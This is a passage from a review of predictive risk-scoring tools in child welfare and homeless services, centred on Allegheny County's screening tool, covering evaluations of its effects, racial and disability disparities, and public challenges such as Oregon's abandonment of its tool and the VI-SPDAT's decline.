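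Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) studied the second version of the model in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*. They asked whether staff screened in more of the higher-risk children and took further action for them, and whether later referrals and removals fell. The timing again makes the model's effect harder to isolate, because the county had introduced its low-risk notice only a month before the new model.

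Their choice of outcomes shows how little agreement there is about what counts as success. They counted fewer removals as an improvement, while the Northampton researchers present a rise in removals among the highest scorers as better targeting. Either view can be right. An agency that finds danger early may be able to help before a removal becomes necessary, but one that had been overlooking badly hurt children ought to remove more of them. A change in the number of removals means little unless someone also checks how the children fared.

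### Comparing many places at once

Other research covers more places but lacks experimental control. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise a 2024 study in which Eiermann compared 121 counties. He found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments where agencies used predictive tools, and a possible increase in interventions for poorer families. Those agencies used the tools during investigations, after a screener had sent the referral on, so the result is weak evidence about scores used at the hotline. Counties that buy a model may also differ from those that do not, for example in their budgets or in whether they are under pressure after a child's recent death. But the study is a useful check on the trials, which took place in agencies willing to be studied closely.

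Without random assignment, results can change direction from one comparison to another, as they did in Haim and Vaithianathan's data from a western county. In one comparison, children whose teams had used the score were 3.2 percentage points less likely to be reported again within 720 days. In another, with fewer referrals, 56% of the children whose teams had used the score were reported again, compared with 51% of the others. Removal rates within the same period were 2.1% with the score and 1.7% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Team leaders chose when to open the score and may have opened it for the families that worried them most, so neither comparison can show whether using the score changed anything for the children.

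### Who built the tools and who tested them

The Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology, led by Rhema Vaithianathan, developed the tools in all three randomised trials, and she also led the team behind Allegheny's. The evidence therefore mostly covers one family of models, introduced with the agency's cooperation. A cheaper product from another supplier, or the same model in an agency where workers were hostile to it, might do worse.

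The evaluators were more independent than the tools' common origin suggests, but not completely independent. Grimon and Mills work at universities in Sweden and the United States, and the Princeton Center for Health and Wellbeing funded their project. But their trial belonged to a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, another of the AFST's developers, and the Centre supplied the scores and ran the randomisation that went wrong. Eiermann and his co-authors state that none of them helped to develop the Douglas County tool. Allegheny County published the Stanford evaluations of its own system. Vaithianathan, the Centre's director, co-wrote the study with Haim, which Stanford Law School partly funded.

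This is common in the field, since nobody can run a trial without the people who operate the software. Registering outcomes in advance limits researchers' ability to pick favourable ones later, and Grimon and Mills list where they departed from their plan. The modest findings in Douglas County and the western county also suggest that the literature does not report only good news.

### What the evaluations left out

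An investigation can itself hurt a family. Parents may be frightened or ashamed, children may have to answer a stranger's questions about their home, and in some states a confirmed allegation goes on a register that can bar a parent from certain jobs. None of the evaluations measured these effects. Hospital records would show a broken arm, but not a lost job, a child's fear of being taken away, or a mother who stops confiding in a teacher because the teacher might call the hotline. They would also leave out much of the neglect that makes up most referrals, since a child can go without food or supervision for months and never see a doctor.

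This matters less for the trial with hospital data, because the teams carried out no more investigations with scores than without. The total burden on families probably stayed about the same, although it fell on different families. In Northampton, the agency removed more children from the highest-risk group, so the effects of removal matter much more for those children.

The gap also affects the claim that the tool pays for itself. Grimon and Mills estimate that it prevented about 20 cases of maltreatment, each costing the public at least $62,500 in special education, criminal justice and health care. That comes to $1.25 million, against about $280,000 to build and run the tool for two years. The 20 cases come from the comparison of the worst 1%, which the researchers had not planned, but even a quarter of the savings would cover the cost. The calculation leaves out the cost of visits to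 families whose children were never in danger. To estimate that cost, researchers would have to follow parents as well as children, through surveys or records of work, housing and school.

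## What the score did to racial disparities in investigations and removals

Investigated families are disproportionately Black. In Allegheny County, 13.5% of residents are Black, but about half of the referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied involved a Black child. Before the county adopted the AFST, screeners were also more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children. Many critics expected a score built on the county's records to widen that gap. Most of the evidence suggests that the gap narrowed after the launch, but the size of the change depends on which gap one measures.

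### Three ways to measure the gap

The raw gap is the share of Black families' referrals that staff investigate minus the same share for white families. Treating it as a measure of unfairness assumes that the two groups of children are in equal danger on average, and researchers disagree about whether they are. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite national studies in which racial differences in confirmed abuse resemble those in infant mortality and low birth weight, which suggests that poverty exposes more Black children to real risk. They also cite studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and to miss it if the child was white.

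The gap at equal risk score is the difference in how staff treat Black and white families with the same score. It measures disparity accurately only if a score means the same thing for both groups. If the county's records inflate a Black family's score from 14 to 17, and staff treat the family like white families who score 17, the measure shows no gap even though the family faces more scrutiny than it should.

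The gap at equal potential for future maltreatment compares the two races among children who would be maltreated if nobody stepped in, and separately among those who would not. This gap is closest to what most people mean by unequal treatment, but nobody can observe it directly. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate it with a method the economists Baron, Doyle, Emanuel and Hull developed using data from Michigan. They use removal into foster care within six months of being left at home as a proxy for maltreatment. Nobody knows what would have happened to investigated children without the investigation, so the method yields a range instead of a single figure. It also assumes that removals reflect maltreatment equally well for both races.

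An invented example shows how the raw gap relates to the gap at equal potential. A hotline receives 1,000 referrals about Black children and 1,000 about white children, and 60 of the Black children and 30 of the white children would end up in foster care if left at home. Screeners investigate 80% of these endangered children in both groups. Among the rest, they investigate 50% of the Black children and 40% of the white children. In total they investigate 518 Black children and 412 white children, a raw gap of 10.6 points. Black children in the example are twice as likely to be in danger, but that difference explains only about one of those points because the vast majority of children in both groups are not in danger.

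### What the score alone would have done

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if Allegheny County had let the score decide. They used the referrals that staff had discretion over between August 2016 and May 2018, which contained 26,123 records of Black children and 21,623 of white children. They compared what staff did with a rule that would investigate every child on a referral scoring 15 or more, which the screen labelled high risk, and close all other referrals.

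| Per 100 children | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone would investigate | 71 | 51 | 20 |
| Staff closed, against the score | −22 | −18 | |
| Staff added, against the score | +13 | +20 | |
| Staff investigated | 62 | 53 | 9 |

Staff disagreed with the rule in both directions and for both groups, but the disagreements did not cancel out. They lowered the total for Black children by nine and raised it for white children by two. (The paper's text puts the white children whom staff added at 29.5%, but its own counts imply about 19.5%, the figure used here.)

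The size of the gap depends partly on the threshold. A threshold of 15 produces the second-largest gap of any from 10 to 20. Cheng and colleagues chose it because it matches the label on the screen and would lead to investigations of 62% of children, close to the staff's 58%. The staff's gap was smaller than the score's at every threshold the researchers tried. The data come from version 1 of the model. The current version no longer uses the re-referral score, which tended to be higher for Black children, so it might produce a smaller gap if its scores alone decided which children were investigated.

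Judged by later removals and referrals in the county's records, the score alone would have been right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the staff. But the model was trained to predict those outcomes, and the staff's own decisions affected them. The score's accuracy also differed more by race, by 13.5 percentage points compared with 5.4 for the staff.

In 2021 the researchers interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors about how the gap had shrunk. Nine said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. In one case the researchers watched, a judge had asked the agency to look into a family that had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in an investigation. Five screeners said they considered race to allow for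 bias in who gets reported, while others said they never looked at it. Nobody described a deliberate effort to equalise the totals, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place about three years after the decisions, and the researchers had shown staff the figures before asking about them.

The comparison shows how much the staff contributed, although the tool itself never produced the 20-point gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to act alone. But it is also useful wherever a score sets a default. In the same data, 36.9% of Black children and 22.5% of white children had the "mandatory screen-in" label. An office that never overrode the label would pass that whole difference on to families.

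### Before and after the launch

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied what happened when the tool joined the existing process. They used 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, mostly about neglect, all of which screeners could have closed. They counted a referral as Black if it involved at least one Black child, and as white if it involved at least one white child and no Black children. Their basic equation is:

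chance of investigation = a + b × Black + c × after + d × (Black × after)

"Black" is 1 for Black families and 0 for white families, and "after" is 1 for calls that came after the launch in August 2016 and 0 for earlier calls. The gap before the launch is b, the change for white families is c, and the change in the gap is d. If an agency investigated 40% of white referrals and 51% of Black referrals before the launch, and 39% and 47% after it, then b is 11 points, c is −1 and d is −3.

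Estimating the racial gap at equal scores requires controlling for the score, the type of allegation, the type of caller, the number and ages of the children, and any concern about drugs or alcohol. The estimate covers 57,825 referrals from 2013 onwards because earlier referrals have no comparable scores.

| Measure | Gap before the launch, in points | Reduction | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
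| Raw gap in investigations | 10.9 | 3.3 | 31% |
| Gap at equal score | 6.4 | 3.1 | 48% |
| Gap among scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 65% |
| Gap at equal potential for maltreatment | 8.8 to 10.4 | About 3 | About 30% |
| Raw gap in removals within three months | 3.7 | 1.9 | 51% |

Each percentage is the reduction divided by the gap before the launch, which gives about 31% for the raw figures (3.3 ÷ 10.9) and 48% at equal score (3.1 ÷ 6.4). The two reductions are almost the same size, and the second percentage is larger only because the gap at equal score was smaller to begin with. After the launch, screeners were still more likely to investigate Black families, by about 7.6 points in the raw figures and 3.3 points at equal score.

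The racial disparity fell most among referrals with the highest scores, which screeners investigate by default. This fits the idea that the default made decisions more uniform. If screeners had been closing some white families' high-scoring referrals that they would have investigated for a Black family, applying the same default to both would narrow the gap.

The fall in removals is more surprising because investigators never see the score. It must come from a change in which families they visit, unless something else changed at the same time.

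### Testing the before-and-after result

The main weakness of the design is that any other change that affected Black and white families differently around August 2016 could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. The opioid crisis, for example, hit mainly white communities. If it made white families' referrals more serious, staff would have investigated more of them with or without a score. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania had also widened its definition of child abuse and its list of people who must report it. However, the researchers adjusted for the kind of allegation and for drug concerns, and the gap did not show a steady downward trend before the launch. Any rival explanation would also have to account for why the change was concentrated at high scores.

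The year-by-year estimates show that the raw gap dropped sharply when the tool arrived, then partly rebounded over the following years. The reduction lasted among scores of 18 to 20. This suggests that the default at those scores had a lasting effect and that showing staff a score without a default had a weaker one. The score's influence also faded in the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, where staff were free to ignore it.

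For removals, the researchers had a better comparison, with referrals that allege abuse as the control group. These referrals always lead to an investigation, so the score cannot change who is investigated, but any general change in how the agency treats Black and white families should still affect them. Measured against this group, the gap in removals fell by 1.7 points out of 3.5, or 48%. That is very close to the simpler estimate but less certain. The standard error is 0.9 points, so the result is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% range runs from no reduction to nearly the whole gap. The agency had deleted older abuse referrals, so this comparison starts in 2015 and has only about a year and a half of data from before the launch.

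Rittenhouse and colleagues then asked whether the narrower gap came with worse decisions. They counted two kinds of mistake, using removal within six months as the sign that a child had been in danger.

| Per 100 referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child was later removed | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Investigated, but no child was removed | 37.0 | 35.6 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
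| Investigated, but no allegation was confirmed | 21.7 | 17.8 | 24.8 | 20.2 |

Needless investigations and missed removals both became less common for Black and white families. Missed removals fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. Among abuse referrals, which the score could not affect, needless investigations rose over the same period, so the improvement was probably not part of a general trend. Among the highest-scoring referrals, however, more investigations ended without a removal than before. The researchers argue that some of those families may have received useful help.

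However, the tool did little to narrow the gaps between the two groups' error rates. The gap in investigations that ended without a removal was 5.8 points before the launch and 5.6 after it. The gap in missed removals did not change.

Removal is also a poor measure of mistakes. After staff close a referral, the child can enter foster care only if the agency becomes involved again, usually because someone makes another report. Closing the referral of a child in danger therefore counts as a correct decision if nobody reports the child again. And if investigators or judges remove Black children more readily, some closed referrals about Black families will look like mistakes when they were not. The researchers acknowledge that removals can be biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed the bias, so a before-and-after comparison is still informative. This is reasonable for trends,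 but it does not make the levels reliable, including the estimates of the gap at equal potential, which also rely on removals.

They also looked at 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 calls both before and after the launch. The gap between how often each screener investigated Black and white families varied much less among screeners after the launch. This suggests that the tool narrowed the gaps of the screeners who had the widest ones. But if a screener handled only ten Black and ten white families, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points, so some of the early outliers may have been new staff with few calls. The first Stanford evaluation of the tool found no evidence that screeners had become more consistent overall.

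Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, the two co-authors who helped build the AFST, disclose that they still work with the county and have interests in a data analytics company. The lead author did not help build the tool. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, a summary from September 2023, a draft of the same study reported that the tool had closed 73% of the gap in removals, compared with about half in the published version.

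### Why both studies can be right

Cheng and colleagues found that the score alone would have produced larger racial disparities than staff who had the score did. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that giving staff the score reduced the disparities in their decisions. These results are compatible because the first study compares staff who had the score with the score alone, and the second compares them with staff who did not have it.

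In an invented example, a county receives 100 referrals about Black families and 100 about white families. Sixty of the Black families and 40 of the white families have high scores. Without the tool, screeners investigate 75% of the high-scoring Black families, 60% of the high-scoring white families and 25% of everyone else. A default then raises the investigation rate for high scorers in both groups to 80% and changes nothing else.

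| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Screeners without the tool | 55 | 39 | 16 |
| Screeners with the default | 58 | 47 | 11 |

The score alone produces the widest gap because Black families more often have high scores. The default still narrows the screeners' gap because it removes the difference in how they treated families with the same score. Some of that difference might have come from prejudice, and some might have come from information the score did not include.

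Following the score more closely therefore does not always reduce the raw gap. If the screeners in the example had treated high-scoring families equally from the start, a stronger default could only have widened the gap.

### Investigating more white families

In the example, the gap narrows although staff investigate three more Black families than before, so Black parents might fairly object that this has done nothing for them. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in their before-and-after figures. The share of Black children whom staff investigated rose from 52.5% to 61.8%, and the share of white children rose from 41.2% to 52.8%, so the gap fell from 11.3 points to 9. The researchers do not credit the tool with this change, because the county had no control group and other policies and the mix of calls were changing too.

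Rittenhouse and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share of Black referrals that staff investigated fell by 4.0 points and the share of white referrals by 0.7, before adjustment. After adjustment for the year and season, the share fell by 0.8 points for Black families and rose by 2.5 for white families. Black families faced somewhat fewer investigations in both versions, but in the adjusted figures most of the narrowing of the racial gap comes from extra investigations of white families. The two studies cover different years, and one counts children while the other counts referrals, which gives large families less weight. Allegheny County reports an overall rise of only 2 points in a later comparison, so the rise of about ten points in Cheng and colleagues' data looks unusual and should be treated with caution.

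The objection is weaker for removals. In the simplest version of the comparison with abuse referrals, the removal rate for referrals that the score could affect fell by about 1.4 percentage points for Black families and rose by about 0.5 points for white families. Most of the narrowing of the racial gap therefore came from fewer Black families losing a child, although these figures are not adjusted for other changes.

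Extra investigations of white families were probably the larger reason that racial disparities narrowed among high scorers. The tool raised investigation rates mainly for high scorers, and missed removals fell by a larger proportion for white families. If investigations protect children, the old process had been overlooking white children in danger, and the tool helped correct that. But if they mostly frighten families, the tool spread the harm more evenly.

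### Results from other evaluations

Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score in their Colorado trial, so other changes in the county cannot explain a difference between the groups. Teams without access to the score were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child, and the gap was almost the same among children with equal scores. Access to the score cut the gap by an estimated 13 points. But only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about 34 points to an increase of 8.

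The clearest change was among children with below-average scores. In the main analysis, access to the score cut the racial gap for these children from 43 percentage points to about 3. Some of the groups behind this result contained only 23 children, so a different decision about one child would have moved that group's rate by more than 4 points. The agency had no record of race for 29% of the children, and the main analysis counts them as not Black. Filling in the missing records from hospital data gives a smaller reduction that is not statistically significant, and so does the preregistered analysis.

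Colorado's pattern is the reverse of Allegheny's, where the disparity narrowed most at high scores. Low scores may have reassured the Colorado teams about Black families they would otherwise have investigated, while Allegheny's default may have pushed staff to investigate high-scoring white families they would otherwise have left alone. The Colorado trial found no sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm as a result, but it included too few of them to rule this out.

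Grimon and Mills also used their simulation of the score acting alone to compare disparities. Gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller when teams used the score than they would have been if the score alone had decided, although some of the differences were imprecise. Relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams investigated without it. Cheng and colleagues made the same comparison for Allegheny County, which used a different model, and found similar results.

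The trial's evidence on health is weaker. Without a score, Black children were 0.38 standard deviations higher than other children on the index of hospital visits. Access to the score cut that difference by about 60%, but neither the difference nor the reduction is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities across race, ethnicity, sex and income taken together, but the researchers later traced that result to an error in how they used their statistical software.

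The county's 2023 summary relied on those drafts. It listed the Colorado results as significant and described "striking alignment" between three studies that all found smaller racial gaps. In the county's own Stanford evaluation, the gap in investigations fell by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared, but the summary did not mark either change as statistically significant. The only significant change was in how often staff opened a case for services after an investigation. The follow-up period, from October 2019 to March 2021, overlapped with the pandemic. The earlier Stanford evaluation found that accuracy improved mainly for white families, so the gap in accuracy may have widened even as the gap in investigations narrowed.

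All three studies still point in the same direction, and that agreement is some evidence. But the best-supported finding is narrower than the county's summary suggests. In one county, a default to investigate high-scoring families was associated with a lasting reduction in the racial gap among those families.

Other places may not see the same result. In the Northampton trial, staff responded to high scores by removing more children. If more Black than white children have high scores, as in Allegheny County, this response could widen the raw gap in removals even if staff treated families with the same score alike.

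A hotline score also applies only to call screening. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study by Baron, Doyle, Emanuel and Hull, which found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of that difference. Even if a tool removed all racial disparity from screening, most of the gap would remain, as would any bias in whom teachers, doctors and neighbours report.

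## How families, residents and campaigners have contested the scores

Allegheny County does not disclose families' scores to parents or their lawyers, according to Ho and Burke's *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* (2023), an Associated Press (AP) report. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who defends parents in family court, told the AP in 2022 that many people did not know the county had such a tool (*An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, WHYY's reprint of the AP's first investigation).

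The family courts hold hearings in private and seal their records, so the AP's reporters could not identify any family that the tool had flagged for a mandatory investigation. Because they have few individual cases to examine, lawyers, academics and journalists have mostly argued about the tools as a whole.

### What a scored person can find out and correct

People on a housing list are somewhat better placed to contest their scores because they supply the answers themselves. The table compares the VI-SPDAT in Los Angeles with the AFST.

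| | Housing in Los Angeles | Hotline in Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the score | The person answers the survey, though staff may be unable to explain the result | The family takes no part in the scoring and may never hear of it |
| Seeing the result | Some clients learn their score, but staff often do not tell them their place in the queue | Neither parents nor their lawyers may see it |
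| Correcting a mistake | The person can retake the survey | Parents cannot tell which of their records raised the score |
| Challenging the outcome | Mostly through a caseworker | Parents can oppose a removal in court, but cannot tell what part the score played in the investigation |

Suppose a clerk enters another man's jail booking in a father's file, and the error raises his daughter's score from 16 to 18. An investigator visits, finds nothing wrong and closes the case. The father never learns about the booking, so it stays in his file and counts again the next time someone reports the family to the hotline.

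A homeless woman whose survey missed her heart condition can mention it at her next interview, if she knows it matters and is offered one. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of how people challenge decisions about public services in the United States and rural India, found that applicants relied heavily on intermediaries, who made them feel safer about objecting, helped them write effective appeals and pressed officials to respond. In India, charity workers went from door to door, but many of the American applicants did not know whom to call. Applicants in Charlotte also depend on others to contest their housing scores, because caseworkers bring the challenges to the review committee.

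Keeping the scores secret protects parents in one way. If their lawyer could obtain the score, the county's lawyer could probably use it too. A judge who heard that a child had scored 20 might treat the number as evidence against the parents, although in the county's test data courts left about 45% of children with that score at home.

Larimer County, Colorado, took the opposite view when it tested a tool modelled on Allegheny's. The county planned to share scores with families if it adopted the tool, and Thad Paul, a manager there, told the AP that withholding them would be unethical. An agency could also tell parents which records the tool had used without telling them the score, so that they could correct a false entry without a judge seeing the score.

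### What affected people asked for

Some affected people do not want to hear about a score. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families involved in the child welfare system, agency staff and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted the system. The researchers recommended more transparency and better communication.

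*Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (2020), slides from a talk by Chouldechova, reports that research participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they saw the offer as a threat if it told a mother that mothers like her had a one-in-five chance of losing their child, and they opposed any mention of a statistical tool.

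An agency could satisfy these participants by using a model to choose the mothers without telling them. The mothers would then be more comfortable with the offer only because they did not know how the agency had found them, so comfort is a doubtful test of whether people accept a tool. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the study, also developed the AFST, and the workshops were meant to help an agency design a model. Participants discussed how to build and present a tool more than whether to have one.

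Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, asked what would make such a model fair. They interviewed eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four parents. Each spent about 90 minutes examining invented cases that resembled Allegheny's data. The researchers asked about three possible rules:

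- The model should ignore a characteristic such as race.
- It should flag the same share of each group as high-risk.
- It should make errors at the same rate in each group.

Participants judged each rule for five characteristics, which gave 60 answers per rule. They favoured equal error rates in 67% of the answers, equal flagging in 43% and ignoring the characteristic in 42%. Many would still accept unequal error rates if equalising them made the model less accurate overall.

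Under the most popular rule, equal error rates, Black families can still face more investigations. In an invented example, 20 of 100 Black children and 10 of 100 white children are in danger. The model catches 80% of the children in danger in both groups and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, so it flags 32 Black children (16 + 16) and 26 white children (8 + 18). To flag equal numbers, the county would have to flag more white children, fewer Black children or both, regardless of the danger to each child.

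Participants split evenly on whether the model should take race into account. One parent feared that including it would allow racism, while a student thought it could help correct past bias. Another student wanted people of colour to get priority because such systems should help those who need it. Giving them priority makes sense if a high score brings help, but many parents who have been through an investigation would see a high score as punishment. Twelve people recruited through universities, social media and parent groups cannot represent the families whom hotlines score.

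In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked independently of any agency and asked whether such models should exist. They ran seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents affected by the system. Most were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would improve outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Only one trusted child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions.

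Parents expected the models to increase surveillance of poor, Black and Latino families. One said she would have to fight "this computer system" as well as the agency. Caseworkers worried that managers would blame them if they disagreed with a score and a child later died.

Some participants wanted to use the data to judge the agencies. One, who had worked in the system for 31 years, said that six open cases on a family meant the agency had failed to help six times. A risk model can count the same six cases against the parents. Others proposed a tool for teachers and other people who must report suspected abuse. It would advise them when a family needed a service instead of a report.

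If agencies kept the models, participants wanted strict limits on their use, regular checks for racial bias and more control for affected families. They also wanted agencies to leave out demographics and postcodes and to consider what families did well. Many preferred changes that needed no model, such as better training and pay for workers, smaller caseloads and direct payments to families.

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use these models, but some participants thought a model could reduce individual workers' bias while slower reforms went ahead. Two workers wanted to abolish the child welfare system but keep the tools, while one parent wanted to reform the system and abolish the tools. The researchers recruited participants through their contacts and a parents' organisation, so people with strong objections may have been more likely to join. Few former foster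 children took part. The study shows what some informed critics want, but it does not measure how common their views are among investigated families.

Researchers independent of agencies can ask broader questions, but agencies have little reason to act on the answers, as Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge. Organised opposition can have more effect. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers blocked an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system.

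### Allegheny County and its critics

Virginia Eubanks brought the AFST to a wide audience in her 2018 book, *Automating Inequality*. According to Cheng and colleagues, she argued that such tools collect too much of their data from poor people and are a fundamentally flawed way to improve decisions. Stapleton and colleagues report that the county argued in a published response, as did some participants in their study, that a model can help while larger reforms take shape.

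The version of the model that the county introduced that December left out public benefits records. The county said this was because the records' format had changed, not because of Eubanks's criticism. It kept the tool and its default.

The county defends the score partly by pointing to the weaknesses of the old process. Erin Dalton, its director of human services, told the AP that nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". Cheng and colleagues add that people struggle to use large files systematically in every case, and that ignoring records that could protect a child may itself be unethical. The strength of this argument depends on whether the score improves decisions, and the Colorado trial offers more encouraging evidence of that than the county's own evaluations do.

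Supporters can also point out that the county hired university researchers under a public contract, obtained an ethical analysis before the launch, and published documents on the model and two evaluations by Stanford researchers. The county's analytics website also carries Veale's *Draft Ethical Report* (2019), on another predictive system it was proposing. By contrast, Stapleton and colleagues report that agencies have dropped many models built by private companies because of high error rates and secrecy.

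Much of the evidence against the AFST came from the county's own data. The ACLU auditors used it, as did the Carnegie Mellon University researchers who compared the score with staff decisions. When the AP reported the Carnegie Mellon findings in April 2022, county officials called them "hypothetical", because staff can always override the tool.

The ACLU's auditors showed that the model would rank children almost as well without some of the records the auditors objected to. The county's general defence of the tool does not address this finding, because the county could keep the score and drop those records. Critics were able to find the problem through public documents, but those documents gave families no power to make the county fix it.

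### The disability complaints

The AFST does not include race, so critics of its racial effects have to argue through other variables. But the model has at times used information related to disability, including diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and records of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit whose recipients include people with disabilities. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits discrimination on the basis of disability.

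Several people filed civil rights complaints with the US Department of Justice in the autumn of 2022. Two people told the AP anonymously that lawyers in the department's Civil Rights Division had cited the AP's reporting and urged them to file. Frank filed a complaint in October on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* names the family as the Hackneys and reports that Frank filed or helped with similar claims for two other families.

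The county told the AP that disability data are "predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need more support. Traci LaLiberte, a University of Minnesota expert on child welfare and disability, objected that such data measure something people cannot change, not how they behave towards their children. Her research found that the system disproportionately affects parents with disabilities.

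Both sides could be right about the facts. If agencies and courts remove children from disabled parents too readily, a diagnosis will predict removal accurately, and the same unfairness will affect the scores of other families. The county's point about support would be stronger if a high score led to an offer of help, but at the hotline it leads to an investigation. Disabled parents may well want a home help or a parenting course and still fear a visit that could end in removal.

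The extent of the federal inquiry and any outcome are unclear. Ho and Burke reported in January 2023 that the department had been scrutinising the tool, while ABA Journal reported that the department was prompted to consider a formal investigation. The department declined to comment, and the county said it had not heard from the department. The complaints do not seem to have kept disability data out of the model, since its third version, in use by 2023, again included mental health diagnoses.

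### Oregon goes back to a checklist

Oregon introduced a statewide hotline tool in 2018, inspired by Allegheny's. Its developers tried to address two common objections by using only the agency's own child welfare records, which left out jail and health data, and by adding a "fairness correction" to offset racial bias, but families still could not see their scores.

The AP's investigation appeared in April 2022, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon raised concerns about racial bias. On May 19 the agency emailed staff that hotline workers would stop using the tool at the end of June. Techdirt's *Oregon State Officials Dump AI Tool Used To Initiate Child Welfare Investigations* reports that the email cited "extensive analysis" and the aim to reduce disparities in who gets investigated.

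The agency's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, denied that press coverage had influenced the decision. He said in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use* (2022) that the state had decided in 2021 to replace its screening process. But PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* reports that the state had recently decided to replace the algorithm completely. The state may have planned the new process before the publicity and decided only afterwards to leave the score out.

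Oregon replaced the algorithm with Structured Decision Making, a family of checklists used in Kentucky and many other states. Wyden had objected to giving such important decisions to "untested algorithms", but checklists need testing too. It is unclear whether Oregon's analysis compared the two on the same calls, or whether anyone has compared their results since. The state could have compared them cheaply by having staff complete the checklist for a few months while the algorithm scored the same calls with its results hidden. Researchers could then have followed up the children whom only one of the two would have flagged.

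A California checklist was much worse than a predictive model at identifying children who later went into foster care, although the checklist was used later in the process and foster care is a disputed measure. Some participants in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops recommended checklists, while others said that checklists had their own biases and that workers often bent them. One caseworker admitted routinely overriding the checklist to change the response it recommended. Cheng and colleagues note that automatic data avoid the inconsistency of two workers filling in the same form differently, but that a systematic error in such data can go unnoticed for a long time, as Allegheny's software fault did.

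One advantage of a checklist for families is that a parent's lawyer can read its questions and argue that the worker ticked the wrong box, if the agency discloses the completed form.

Other states dropped their plans with less public argument. California abandoned a proposed statewide model in 2019 after examining its possible effect on racial equity, and Illinois ended its contract for a predictive tool. The WHYY reprint lists Illinois among the places where worries about reliability or racial disparity had stopped such projects. These withdrawals leave the older process in place, and few people ask whether it is fairer.

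### The VI-SPDAT loses its authors

OrgCode, which owns the VI-SPDAT, moved away from the tool before most communities had a replacement. In *The Time Seems Right*, published in December 2020, it proposed a joint effort over a couple of years to create a tool with racial and gender equity in mind. It advised communities to keep using the VI-SPDAT in the meantime, because so many databases and procedures depended on it that stopping suddenly could halt the system.

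A month later OrgCode gave a longer explanation, saying that communities had used the questionnaire however they liked, that few had taken up the improved third version, and that arguments about the tool were distracting people from housing anyone. The company accepted the criticism that it had not designed the tool with racial or gender equity in mind. It also called free distribution without compulsory training "potentially a mistake", and conceded that the final question, about trauma and abuse, may have been the wrong one to ask.

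OrgCode rejected some of the criticism. It repeated its defence that the VI-SPDAT was a triage tool and not an assessment, though the 2014 manual undercuts that claim, and blamed communities for letting the score decide when it was meant only to assist. The company also said advisers had warned it that scoring people by race or gender would break fair housing law. But the Los Angeles researchers showed that a tool can be made fairer without awarding points for race, by changing its questions and their weights.

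Lack of money was a more persuasive excuse. OrgCode had no outside funder, and five people maintained a tool used by communities in three countries. HUD required every community to have a standardised assessment but left a small consultancy to support the most popular one. According to Homeless Hub (2021), HUD was still encouraging its use in January 2021. The same critique argued that another revision would not be enough, because the main questions came from research on who was likely to die rather than a broader idea of vulnerability.

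By then OrgCode had withdrawn its offer to lead the search for a successor, after learning that others were already working on new tools. It stopped supporting the first two versions and promised to support the third only until 2022. *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (National Alliance to End Homelessness, 2022) reports that HUD had begun a demonstration project on racial equity in coordinated entry around the time of the first announcement. In Canada, where many communities also used the questionnaire, CAEH's *Triage and Assessment Tools* offered guidance on what to do next.

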